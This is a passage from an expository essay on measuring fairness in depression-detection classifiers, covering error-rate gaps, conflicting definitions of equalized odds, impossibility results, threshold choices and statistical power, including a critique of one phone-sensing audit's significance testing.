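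The World Health Organization finding is about people whom doctors missed, however, and may not apply to people whom a classifier misses. Doctors mostly miss mild cases, but a classifier that relies on slow speech or time spent at home could just as easily miss a severely depressed person who talks fast and goes out to work. Developers could check this for their own tool by reporting the FNR separately for mild and severe cases in each group. The gap is less alarming if the extra misses in one group are mostly people a point or two above the cutoff.

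Comparing rates leaves out the number of people affected, which also matters. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 adults and a depression prevalence of 11%. If the FNR is 10 points higher in one group, the classifier misses 11 more people there. If the FPR is 10 points higher, it wrongly flags 89 more. The two gaps do equal harm only if one miss is as bad as about eight false alarms. That ratio falls to 2.3 at a prevalence of 30%, as in many interview datasets, and to 1.5 at the 40% found among students in the phone studies. A developer who tests on a dataset where nearly half the people are depressed will therefore underrate an FPR gap in a tool meant for the general population.

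Holm (2024), in *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health*, argues that how a tool distributes its errors across groups is a design choice that reflects values. That choice should start from the tool's purpose. If a health service introduces a classifier because doctors underdiagnose men, an example Holm uses, a higher FNR for men defeats the purpose, whatever the overall error rates. In a clinic with enough staff to follow up every flag, it seems right to give false negatives more weight than false positives. Where nobody follows up flags, or where they go to a manager, the FPR gap deserves at least as much attention as the FNR gap.

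### Difference or ratio

Researchers compare rates between groups by subtracting or dividing them, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of depressed people in one group and 90% in another. The ratio of true positive rates is 0.95, close to 1, which would mean equal rates. But the false negative rates are 5% and 10%, so the classifier misses depressed people twice as often in the second group.

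| Rates in the two groups | Difference | Ratio of smaller to larger | Extra errors per 1,000 people whom the rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 95% and 90% | 5 points | 0.95 | 50 |
| The same, as FNR 5% and 10% | 5 points | 0.50 | 50 |
| TPR 20% and 15% | 5 points | 0.75 | 50 |
| The same, as FNR 80% and 85% | 5 points | 0.94 | 50 |
| FPR 2% and 4% | 2 points | 0.50 | 20 |
| FPR 30% and 34% | 4 points | 0.88 | 40 |

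The difference between two groups' rates is the same size whether a paper uses true positive rates (TPR) or false negative rates (FNR), but the ratio is not. For a sensitive classifier, the TPR ratio always makes the disparity look smaller than the FNR ratio does. Differences and ratios can also rank disparities in false positive rates (FPR) differently. FPRs of 2% and 4% are further apart by ratio than FPRs of 30% and 34%, but the second pair has the larger difference and produces twice as many extra false alarms for the same number of non-depressed people.

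Papers that use ratios often judge them by the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio of at least 0.80 is acceptable. The rule comes from American guidance on hiring, where it compares the shares of applicants whom an employer selects from each group. The version that Hardt and colleagues discuss is a loose form of demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that gets a positive decision, regardless of whether the decisions are correct. When researchers apply the same cutoff to TPRs, it is as lax as it is for accuracy. TPRs of 95% and 76% pass, although the FNRs are then 5% and 24%. TPRs of 20% and 15% fail, although the more urgent problem is that the classifier misses at least 80% of depressed people in both groups.

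Ratios also become erratic when one of the rates is close to zero or based on very few people. Josselyn and colleagues trained models on the records of more than 750,000 outpatient visits in Massachusetts to predict suicide attempts within 90 days, a task related to depression detection. They applied the four-fifths rule to the ratio of TPRs, and most of the ratios for race were below 0.60. But their primary care test data, which covered 112,545 visits, included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, and the specialist data included twelve. With one such patient, the TPR can only be 0% or 100%, so the ratio was bound to be extreme. Josselyn and colleagues caution that these groups are small.

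A gap in false negative rate (FNR) or false positive rate (FPR) can be reported as a ratio or a difference between groups. The ratio shows how many times as likely an error is in one group as in another, and it can reveal a disparity even when errors are rare. The difference is more useful for judging how much harm the gap does, because it can be converted into a number of extra errors. This is the FNR difference multiplied by the number of depressed people in the group with the higher rate, or the FPR difference multiplied by the number of people without depression in that group. Readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference if a paper reports each group's FNR and FPR.

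### One name, several formulas

Papers on depression detection use "equalized odds" for several different quantities. Some use it for 1 minus the TPR gap, which measures only equal opportunity. Josselyn and colleagues likewise define their "equalized odds ratio" as the ratio of TPRs between groups. Neither formula includes the FPR, so a classifier could get a perfect score even if its FPR were five times as high in one group as in another.

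In *Context Matters*, Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues (2026) tested how well programs could detect depression from video of 148 mothers talking with their children and of 50 patients in 135 interviews with clinicians. To compare demographic groups, they divided the lower true positive rate by the higher, did the same for false positive rates, and took the smaller of the two ratios as the equalized odds ratio, which runs from 0 (unfair) to 1 (most fair). By this measure, a simpler program based on measurements of face and head movements was significantly fairer than a neural network in the patient interviews, and the two were about equal for the mothers. Taking the smaller ratio is a strict test because a classifier scores well only if both rates are similar across groups. However, a score of 0.50 does not show which group fares worse, or whether the disparity is in misses or false alarms.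 The race scores for the patient interviews are also fragile, because only 7 of the patients, in 16 sessions, were not White.

Spitale, Cheong and Gunes (2024), in *Underneath the Numbers*, tested three chatbots from late 2023 on interview transcripts and divided the women's rate by the men's. Their formula for equalised odds gives one ratio for depressed people and another for people without depression, but they report a single figure for each chatbot and dataset. For Meta's LLaMA 2 on the DAIC-WOZ interviews, they report 1.10 for equalised odds and 1.04 for equal opportunity, and they describe most such scores as within the acceptable range. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If LLaMA 2 had flagged 90% of depressed men, an equal opportunity ratio of 1.04 would mean that it missed 10% of depressed men and 6.4% of depressed women. If it had flagged 50% of depressed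 men, it would have missed 50% of the men and 48% of the women.

The next table applies these formulas to a hypothetical classifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2% in group a, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4% in group b.

| What the paper calculates | Result |
|---|---|
| The two gaps | FNR 5 points higher and FPR 2 points higher in group b |
| 1 minus the TPR gap | 0.95 |
| Ratio of TPRs, as in Josselyn and colleagues | 0.95 |
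| One ratio for each label, b divided by a, as in Spitale and colleagues | 0.95 and 2.00 |
| Lower of the TPR and FPR ratios, as in Bilalpur and colleagues | 0.50 |

Two papers could report "equalized odds" of 0.95 and 0.50 for the same classifier if they use different formulas, so the higher value does not necessarily mean a fairer classifier. It is safest to rely on the formula, usually given in the methods section, rather than the name. The details to check are whether the formula includes the FPR, whether it uses a difference or a ratio, and, for a ratio, which group's rate is the numerator. Some papers average the TPR and FPR gaps. If the gaps are signed, a TPR 10 points higher and an FPR 10 points lower in the same group average to zero.

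The most useful thing a paper can report is a small table of each group's TPR and FPR, the number of depressed and non-depressed people in each group, and the threshold. Readers can recalculate any of the measures above from these figures. A summary score alone shows at most whether the classifier passed or failed that one test.

### A tool that flags everyone

A program that flags everyone as depressed has an FNR of 0% and an FPR of 100% in every group, so both gaps are zero. Its TPR and FPR ratios are both 1, the best possible score on the strict measure that Bilalpur and colleagues use. It also satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge of any predictor that gives everyone the same answer. Yet it would wrongly flag 700 of the 1,000 younger adults in the earlier example and give their doctors no information about which of them have depression.

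A classifier that flags people at random has equal false negative and false positive rates across groups, apart from chance variation. If it flags 30% of people, it flags about 30% of those with depression and 30% of those without it in every group.

Real classifiers can come close to flagging everyone, as Mistral 7B did in Lin's comparison with an FPR of 73%. A rate that high limits the possible gap between groups. If 73% is the lower of two groups' FPRs, the other can be at most 27 points higher, and the ratio of the lower to the higher cannot fall below 0.73. Some training methods meant to shrink a gap also produce classifiers that flag nearly everyone.

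Suppose one classifier has FNRs of 2% and 3% in two groups and FPRs of 94% and 96%, while a second has FNRs of 20% and 26% and FPRs of 10% and 13%. The first scores as fairer on every measure in this section that compares TPRs or FPRs, by difference or by ratio. But its balanced accuracy is about 0.51, barely better than chance, against 0.83 for the second.

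## Fairness criteria when groups differ in how common depression is

Equal error rates are one of several standards for comparing groups. Demographic parity compares how often the classifier flags people in each group. Predictive parity compares the share of flagged people who are depressed, and calibration compares the share who are depressed among people with the same score. When depression is more common in one group than in another, a classifier can rarely meet all these standards at once. The two invented age groups illustrate this problem, since 300 of the 1,000 younger adults are depressed but only 100 of the 1,000 older adults are.

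### Demographic parity

A classifier satisfies demographic parity if it flags the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

With an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10% in both age groups, the classifier flags 310 younger adults and 170 older ones. To reach parity by flagging more older adults, it would have to flag another 140. It has missed only 20 who are depressed, so at least 120 of the new flags would be false alarms.

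This is why Zhang and colleagues rejected the criterion for the student phone data, in which first-generation, immigrant and non-male students had higher depression levels. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) is about tools that predict reoffending. She considers demographic parity suited to hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional shares, but hard to justify for predicting risk.

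*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a related criterion that accounts for prevalence by dividing the number of people flagged by the number who are actually positive, here depressed. The ratio is 1.03 for the younger adults and 1.70 for the older ones, so the classifier flags far more older adults than are depressed. A perfect classifier would score 1 in both groups.

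Defenders of demographic parity can reply that measured prevalence may be wrong. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a 1970s US Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state cited young men's higher rate of drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home.

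Questionnaires could distort depression figures in a similar way if, for example, men report fewer symptoms than equally ill women. Demographic parity would then push a classifier in the right direction by making it flag more men. But it would be exactly right only if true prevalence were equal, and it would not help find the depressed men whom the labels miss. I still think it is a poor target for a depression screen, although rejecting it does not prove that the measured difference in prevalence is real.

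### Predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

A flag then indicates the same probability of depression in every group. The classifier with equal error rates falls far short of this criterion. Its PPV is 240/310, or 77%, for younger adults and 80/170, or 47%, for older ones, so more than half of flagged older adults do not have depression.

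Calibration applies the same idea to the risk score, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to be depressed, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = b) for every score s

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use a stricter version of calibration, in which the share of people with a given score who are depressed must equal that score in each group. For example, 30% of the women and 30% of the men with a score of 0.3 must be depressed. Kleinberg et al. point out that without calibration, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

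A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova notes. Suppose the classifier flags 200 people in each of two groups, and every flagged person has a score of 0.6 or 0.9. If the first group has 100 people at each score, its positive predictive value (PPV) is 75%. If the second has 150 people at 0.6 and 50 at 0.9, its PPV is 67.5%, although each score corresponds to the same probability of depression in both groups.

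A calibrated classifier can also make very bad predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that bases its credit scores only on an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If Black and White applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates. Similarly, a depression classifier would be calibrated if it gave everyone the depression rate of their age group as a score, such as 0.30 for younger adults and 0.10 for older adults. With a threshold of 0.25, it would flag all the younger adults and miss every depressed older adult.

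### How prevalence links PPV to the error rates

In a group of N people with prevalence p, the classifier correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. The number of wrong flags for each correct one is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for FPR gives the equation in Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

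The odds of depression, p/(1 − p), are 0.43 for the younger adults and 0.11 for the older ones. Because the odds differ, PPV, FNR and FPR cannot all be equal across the two groups. If PPV stays at 77% and FNR at 20% for the older adults, their FPR has to be 0.11 × 0.29 × 0.80, or 2.6%. This gives 23 false alarms among the 900 older adults without depression, compared with 90 if the error rates were equal.

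Chouldechova lists three ways to resolve the conflict, each of which lets one of the rates differ between groups. The table shows all three applied to the two age groups.

| Rates kept equal | Rate that differs | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR 20%, FPR 10% | PPV | 77% | 47% |
| PPV 77%, FNR 20% | FPR | 10% | 2.6% |
| PPV 77%, FPR 2.6% | FNR | 79% | 20% |

The last option would be unacceptable in a depression screen, because the classifier would miss four in five depressed younger adults. The middle option is more appealing, but moving the threshold alone would not achieve it. Suppose the scores of depressed and non-depressed people form two bell curves of equal width, equally far apart in both age groups. Raising the older adults' threshold until their PPV reached 77% would then raise their FNR to about 51%. Keeping their FNR at 20% would require a classifier that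 separates depressed from non-depressed people better among older adults than among younger ones.

### Two impossibility results

Much of this work grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020), the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, against 23.5% of the White ones. Defenders of COMPAS answered that its scores were calibrated. Both claims were correct, and they could both hold because the groups had different rearrest rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants (Long, 2020).

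Chouldechova showed that, for yes/no predictions, if two groups differ in prevalence but have the same PPV, they cannot have both the same FNR and the same FPR. This follows from the equation above. The exception is a classifier that flags some depressed people in each group and raises no false alarms. Its PPV is 100% and its FPR is zero in both groups, so its FNRs can also be equal.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for depressed people in every group, and the same average score for people without depression in every group. Scores can meet all three only if depression is equally common in every group or perfect prediction is possible.

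A few lines of algebra show why. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the prevalence. If x is the average score of people without depression and y that of depressed people, then

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, and so x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, but the right side is 0.43 for the younger adults and 0.11 for the older ones. The groups can therefore have the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. No depression classifier is nearly perfect, so the conflict is mild only between groups with similar prevalence. The conflict applies equally to doctors who estimate risk without a computer.

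Hellman's hypothetical disease test shows how much detection rates can differ between groups even when positive predictive value (PPV) is about the same. Of 100 "Greens" who take the test, 66 are sick, compared with 38 of 100 "Blues". A positive result is correct about 75% of the time in both groups, but the test detects 91% of the sick Greens and only 42% of the sick Blues. A developer who checked only PPV would miss this gap.

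### The argument for equal false negative rates

The case for equalising FNR in a depression screen has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A miss denies care to someone who needs it.
2. People with equal need should have an equal chance of being missed.
3. Therefore FNR should be the same in every group.

Premise 1 holds only where a flag leads to care, and flags often don't. Premise 2 is hard to reject. But the conclusion follows only if the depressed people in each group are equally in need, and depression may be more severe in one group than in another.

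Suppose a classifier detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones in both groups.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases, as a share of depressed members | 60% | 20% |
| Severe cases detected | 95% | 95% |
| Mild cases detected | 60% | 60% |
| All cases detected | 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% = 81% | 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 67% |
| FNR | 19% | 33% |

The false negative rate is 14 percentage points higher in group b, even though two people with equally severe depression have the same chance of being missed whichever group they belong to. Treating equally severe cases alike therefore doesn't guarantee equal false negative rates. Lowering the threshold for group b would close the gap, but people with mild depression would then be more likely to get care in group b than in group a.

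A classifier can also treat groups unequally when their FNRs are equal. If it missed 39% of severe cases and 14% of mild cases in group b, its FNR there would be 19%, the same as in group a, but it would miss only 5% of severe cases in group a.

The premises therefore support equal FNRs among people with similarly severe depression. Chouldechova notes that analysts can apply any of these criteria within subgroups, and she did something similar for COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high, so differences in the mix of cases explained only part of the gap. An auditor of a depression tool could adjust for questionnaire scores in the same way, given enough depressed people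 in each group.

### Risk distributions and a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates as a goal even when severity is not an issue. They start from a person's true risk, which here is the probability of depression given everything the classifier knows. Flagging someone is worthwhile when

risk ≥ (b_TN + c_FP) / (b_TN + b_TP + c_FN + c_FP)

where b_TN and b_TP are the benefits of correct decisions (true negatives and true positives) and c_FN and c_FP the costs of a miss and a false alarm. If correct decisions count as zero, a miss as 5 and a false alarm as 1, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. If the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, so is the best threshold.

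A single threshold gives people with the same risk of depression the same classification, but it produces unequal error rates when the distribution of risk differs between groups. The next table uses the same bell curves as before.

| Rule | FNR, younger | FNR, older | FPR, younger | FPR, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone at 41% risk or more | 20% | 42% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Flag everyone at 17% risk or more | 8% | 22% | 24% | 9% |
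| Equal error rates: flag younger adults at 41%, older adults at 15% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

With a single threshold of 41%, the classifier misses depressed older adults twice as often as depressed younger adults. Equalising these miss rates means flagging an older adult with a 20% risk but not a younger adult with a 35% risk. Holm describes the same consequence for a depression algorithm in primary care. Equal sensitivity for men and women requires different thresholds, so some men and women who are equally likely to be depressed will get different results.

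Compared with the 41% threshold, the equal-rates rule finds 22 more depressed older adults per 1,000 and raises 65 more false alarms. A developer who thinks this worthwhile presumably gives misses a large weight, which would also justify a lower threshold for younger adults. Flagging everyone at 17% reduces the older adults' FNR to 22%, almost as low as under equal error rates, and also misses fewer younger adults. With that weighting, the high FNR for older adults partly reflects a threshold that was too high for everyone.

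Corbett-Davies and Goel add that error rates depend on people far from the threshold, whose treatment is not in doubt. Suppose a clinic starts screening 500 more plainly well older adults, and the classifier flags none of them. Starting from the equal error rates, the older adults' FPR falls from 10% to 6.4%, although nobody's treatment has changed.

They also dispute Hardt and colleagues' claim that requiring equal error rates encourages better data collection. In the COMPAS data, the scores ranked defendants by risk about as well among Black defendants as among White defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, yet the FPR was much higher for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the scores for Black defendants less informative, and the FPRs became equal only when the AUC for that group had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. A developer who looks only at the FPR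 gap could therefore close it by making the tool worse.

### Coins and exam grades

Hedden argues that most statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness, and that unequal prevalence isn't the only reason they fail. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its probability of landing heads and enters one of two rooms at random. A program predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, and room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, each room has ten heads, so prevalence is equal.

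In rooms A and B respectively, the program's FNR is 10% and 40%, its FPR is 30% and 40%, and its PPV is 75% and 60%. It satisfies only one of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, calibration. But no program could predict better, and this one ignores which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that violating the other criteria does not in itself make the program unfair, though it may be evidence of unfairness.

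*People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, distinguishes people from coins in a way that matters for depression. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, but a depression classifier has to estimate a person's risk from data about other people. Holm points out that an individual may be much more or less likely to be depressed than others with similar data.

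Developers also choose which data to collect. If speech reveals depression clearly in younger adults and poorly in older ones, the older adults are in the position of room B, but better data might change that. Hedden's opponents and allies could agree that people can legitimately complain about an FNR gap that better data would remove. Long accepts that people may object to a calibrated procedure if it exposes them to more errors than necessary, and Corbett-Davies and Goel warn against ignoring useful information.

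Long's own argument uses exam grades. A teacher gives papers an A or a B, and in each of two classes, 20% of the Bs should have been As. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A and 2 of them get a B. In the second, 10 papers deserve an A and 4 of them get a B. The FPR is 10% in the first class and 40% in the second. A student in the second class who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that he has no reason to wish he had been in the first class, where a B was just as likely to be wrong. If being in the other group would have made no difference, the higher FPR does not show that his group was treated unfairly.

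Long's argument depends on measuring a person's risk of error by the chance that a given grade is wrong. A defender of equal error rates can answer that what matters to a student who deserves an A is the chance of getting one. For a depression screen, Long's measure concerns people with a particular result or score, while the false negative rate concerns everyone who is depressed. A patient cannot choose between these measures in advance because nobody yet knows who is depressed, and this is the strongest point in Long's favour.

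Long also considers a case closer to screening, in which people at high risk of rearrest receive money. Equal FPRs would then require a higher threshold for the group with more rearrests, so fewer of its members would get the money. Similarly, if a clinic offered care to everyone it flagged, equalising FPRs would require a higher threshold for the group with more depression, which would withhold care from some of the people most likely to need it.

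### Error-rate gaps as a warning sign

Hellman defends error rates as a measure of fairness, but doesn't claim that they must be equal. She argues that PPV and calibration bear on what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. A doctor needs to know that a flag means the same thing for men and women, but that alone doesn't settle whether depressed men and women are treated fairly.

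Hellman recommends comparing the ratio of FPR to FNR between groups. In her disease test, the ratio is about 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues, so the FPR is higher than the FNR for the Greens and lower for the Blues. Hellman says that such a difference is a reason to suspect unfairness but does not itself constitute it. The tool may rely on biased data, or it may compound an earlier injustice. A depression classifier that uses health records could do both. If doctors have diagnosed depression less often in one group, its members have fewer past diagnoses and prescriptions on file, and the classifier may therefore give them lower scores.

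This warning sign is weak because it appears very often. In the table of thresholds, applying the 41% threshold to both groups gives a ratio of 0.5 for younger adults and 0.07 for older ones, although the classifier separates depressed from non-depressed people equally well in each. An auditor therefore has to work out how much of a gap differences in prevalence and severity would produce before treating the rest as suspicious.

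Hellman would prefer to make the tool more accurate, if necessary by using race or sex to decide how to interpret other data. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that ignoring group membership can be unfair. Less than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score, so a score calculated without regard to sex overstated the women's risk.

A later defence, Lazar and Stone's *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), puts more responsibility on developers. It rejects the view that engineers should focus on model performance and leave social costs to policymakers. It argues that a predictive model is subject to its own standards of justice, separate from those for the decisions people make with it. On this view, the developer of a depression screen that works poorly for older adults cannot leave the problem to the clinic that sets the threshold.

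### When different thresholds are justified

None of these arguments rules out separate thresholds for different groups. Long, and Corbett-Davies and Goel, allow them when errors do more harm in one group than in another. Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm for younger adults but eight times as bad for older adults, because older adults have fewer other chances of a diagnosis. The thresholds would then be 17% for younger adults and 11% for older adults. The lower threshold would reduce older adults' FNR, but the developer would be justifying it by the greater harm of a miss and would need evidence of that harm.

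For a clinic that follows up on the people it flags, a reasonable starting point is therefore a calibrated score with one threshold, based on the harms of false positives and false negatives. The developer should then compare FNRs among people with similar severity and investigate any gap that remains. The case for equal FNRs is stronger where the labels are doubtful, because calibration depends on accurate labels. If a questionnaire identified only two-thirds of depressed men but all depressed women, and never gave a false positive, a man with a score of 17% would have a true risk of about 25%. Men would then need a higher true risk than women to reach the same threshold, even though the scores looked perfectly calibrated.

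## Telling a real gap from chance

A gap that appears in a test sample may not exist in the wider population. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of depressed women and 20% of depressed men in the population. If a developer tests it on 20 depressed people of each gender, the number of misses will differ between the two groups about five times in six. An auditor needs to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, and whether the sample was large enough to reveal a real one.

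### Why FNR gaps need the most people

Only a group's depressed members count towards its FNR. The number needed in each group to tell two rates, p₁ and p₂, apart is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if no true gap existed. They also aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap is real.

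| FNRs to tell apart | Depressed people per group | People screened per group, 15% prevalence | People screened per group, 40% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 79 | 527 | 198 |
| 20% and 35% | 136 | 907 | 340 |
| 20% and 30% | 291 | 1,940 | 728 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,091 | 7,273 | 2,728 |

The 907 people in the second row include 771 without depression, which is more than enough to detect a 5-point gap in FPR (10% versus 15%). For FNR, the same sample is only large enough to detect a gap of 15 points or more.

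Few medical datasets are large enough to reveal small gaps. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of bias testing for clinical risk models, simulated a true 5-point gap in error rates. The test detected the gap 9% of the time with 500 people per group and 73% of the time with 8,000 per group. The 78 subgroups in the study's benchmark had a median of 308 patients and a minimum of 30.

A TPR measured on very few depressed people is very imprecise. If a classifier detects none of three depressed people in a group, the measured TPR is 0%, but the 95% interval runs from 0% to 71%, using a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. The classifier might miss nearly all depressed people in that group, or it might detect two-thirds of them.

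Some auditors exclude groups below a minimum size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. This removes the least reliable comparisons, but with 30 depressed people per group, a test has 80% power only for a gap in false negative rates as large as 20% versus 53%.

### Eight classifiers and 480 tests

Zhang and colleagues used significance tests in their audit of phone-sensing classifiers. They took nine classifiers from a public benchmark and dropped one because its balanced accuracy came out about 11 points below the published figure. The data cover roughly 500 students, some of whom took part in more than one spring between 2018 and 2021. This gives about 700 sets of records, each labeled with one end-of-term BDI-II score.

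Eight classifiers, five sensitive attributes, four years and three measures make 480 tests.

Zhang and colleagues marked each prediction 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then compared the two groups' marks with a Mann-Whitney U test. This test takes every possible pair with one person from each group and counts how often the person from one group has the higher mark, with a tie counting as half. Because the only marks are 0 and 1, this amounts to comparing the percentage of correct predictions in each group. The accuracy test uses all the students, the FNR test only the depressed students and the FPR test only the others.

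The paper's worked example has 20 invented people, 6 of them in a "protected" group. The paper does not give p-values for this example, so those in the last column come from the test's usual normal approximation.

| | Protected group | Other group | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions, everyone | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 45 points | 0.07 |
| Misses among the depressed (FNR) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 55 points | 0.16 |
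| False alarms among the rest (FPR) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 28 points | 0.54 |

None of these gaps is statistically significant, even though the classifier misses depressed people in the protected group almost four times as often. A 95% interval for the FNR gap runs from 7 percentage points in the protected group's favour to 81 percentage points against it.

The real tests were not much larger. Seven hundred records over four years is about 175 a year, and roughly 40% of the questionnaires were positive, which leaves around 70 depressed students a year. If an attribute splits them into two groups of 35, the FNR test has 80% power only if the gap is at least as large as about 20% against 50%. It would detect a gap of 20% against 35% about three times in ten. Most of the attributes probably split the students unevenly, which usually lowers the power further.

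### What the audit found

Zhang and colleagues report that every classifier had a significant gap on at least one attribute, and that the two with the highest balanced accuracy tended to have fewer significant gaps. All the classifiers had fewer in 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak. They tentatively attribute this to the pandemic overshadowing other differences between students.

A simpler explanation for part of the 2020 result may be that groups differed less in depression prevalence that year, since accuracy gaps tend to be smaller when prevalence is more similar. Zhang and colleagues found significant differences in BDI-II scores between groups for four of the five attributes in 2019 and two in 2021, but for none in 2020. This can't be the whole explanation, because the scores did not differ significantly in 2018 either. Fewer significant results also do not necessarily mean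 smaller gaps.

No journal version has replaced the 2024 preprint. *Towards Human-Centered Behavioral Sensing for Student Support* (Zhang, 2025), the lead author's doctoral dissertation, repeats the preprint's method and results table.

### Cutoffs in place of results

Anyone who runs many tests will get some significant results by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are due to chance. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a cutoff of (i/m) × 0.05, where i is the rank and m is the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its cutoff counts as significant, as do all those ranked before it.

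The next table applies the correction to five invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Cutoff | At or below its cutoff? | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.01 | No | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | Yes | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 | No | 0.200 |

The standard procedure counts the first four results as significant because the fourth is the last to meet its cutoff. Zhang and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, which compares each p-value only with its own cutoff. Under that rule, the strongest result here would not count as significant, but the next three would.

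The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues label the entries in their results table "adjusted p-values" but calculate them with the cutoff formula. With five tests at a time, that formula can produce only 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, apart from ties, and the table contains no other values. An entry of 0.01 means only that the attribute had the smallest p-value of its five, whether that was 0.0001 or 0.6. A reader who took the entries for adjusted p-values would conclude that all 480 gaps were significant, when only those printed in red were.

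The table therefore doesn't show the size or direction of any gap. A reader cannot tell whether a classifier missed depression more often in immigrants or in non-immigrants, or whether the gap was 12 points or 50.

The correction also covers only five tests at a time. If no real gaps existed, each set of five independent tests would still have about a 5% chance of at least one significant result. The audit contains 96 such sets, so about five would produce a significant result by chance. Each classifier has 12 sets, so a classifier with no real gaps would have about a 46% chance of at least one significant gap.

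By that estimate, three or four of the eight classifiers would show a gap by chance, and all eight did. The calculation is rough, because the same students appear in many of the tests, but it suggests that some of the gaps are real, though not which ones. If the correction covered all 480 tests, a single result that stood out from the rest would need a p-value of about 0.0001 to be significant, not 0.01.

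### Classifiers that barely predict

Six of the eight classifiers had balanced accuracies close to 0.5, and some may have given nearly everyone the same answer. A classifier that does this would pass the FNR and FPR tests in any population.

The table contains a hint that this happened. Zhang and colleagues name each classifier after its lead developer, and the Wang classifier had a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500 in 2019. Its five FNR entries for that year are all 0.03, and so are its five FPR entries. Five tied p-values would share the middle rank, 3, whose cutoff is 0.03, and ties would be expected if the classifier made the same prediction for everyone, because the groups would not differ. But the Wahle classifier shows the same pattern in 2018 with a balanced accuracy of 0.538, so uniform predictions may not explain every case.

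If a classifier gives everyone the same prediction, its accuracy gap equals the difference in prevalence. A significant accuracy gap then shows only that depression is more common in one group, which was already known from the questionnaires. An auditor should therefore check that a classifier predicts better than chance in each group before testing it for fairness.

### Adding first-generation status

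Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove a gap from the classifier they call Xu_interpretable. It had high balanced accuracy and only one significant result in 60 tests, an FNR gap in 2020 between first-generation students and others. When they added first-generation status as an input in both training and testing, that gap was no longer significant, but two new gaps between male and non-male students appeared in 2021, one in accuracy and one in FPR. They present this as a trade-off in which reducing bias on one attribute introduces it on another.

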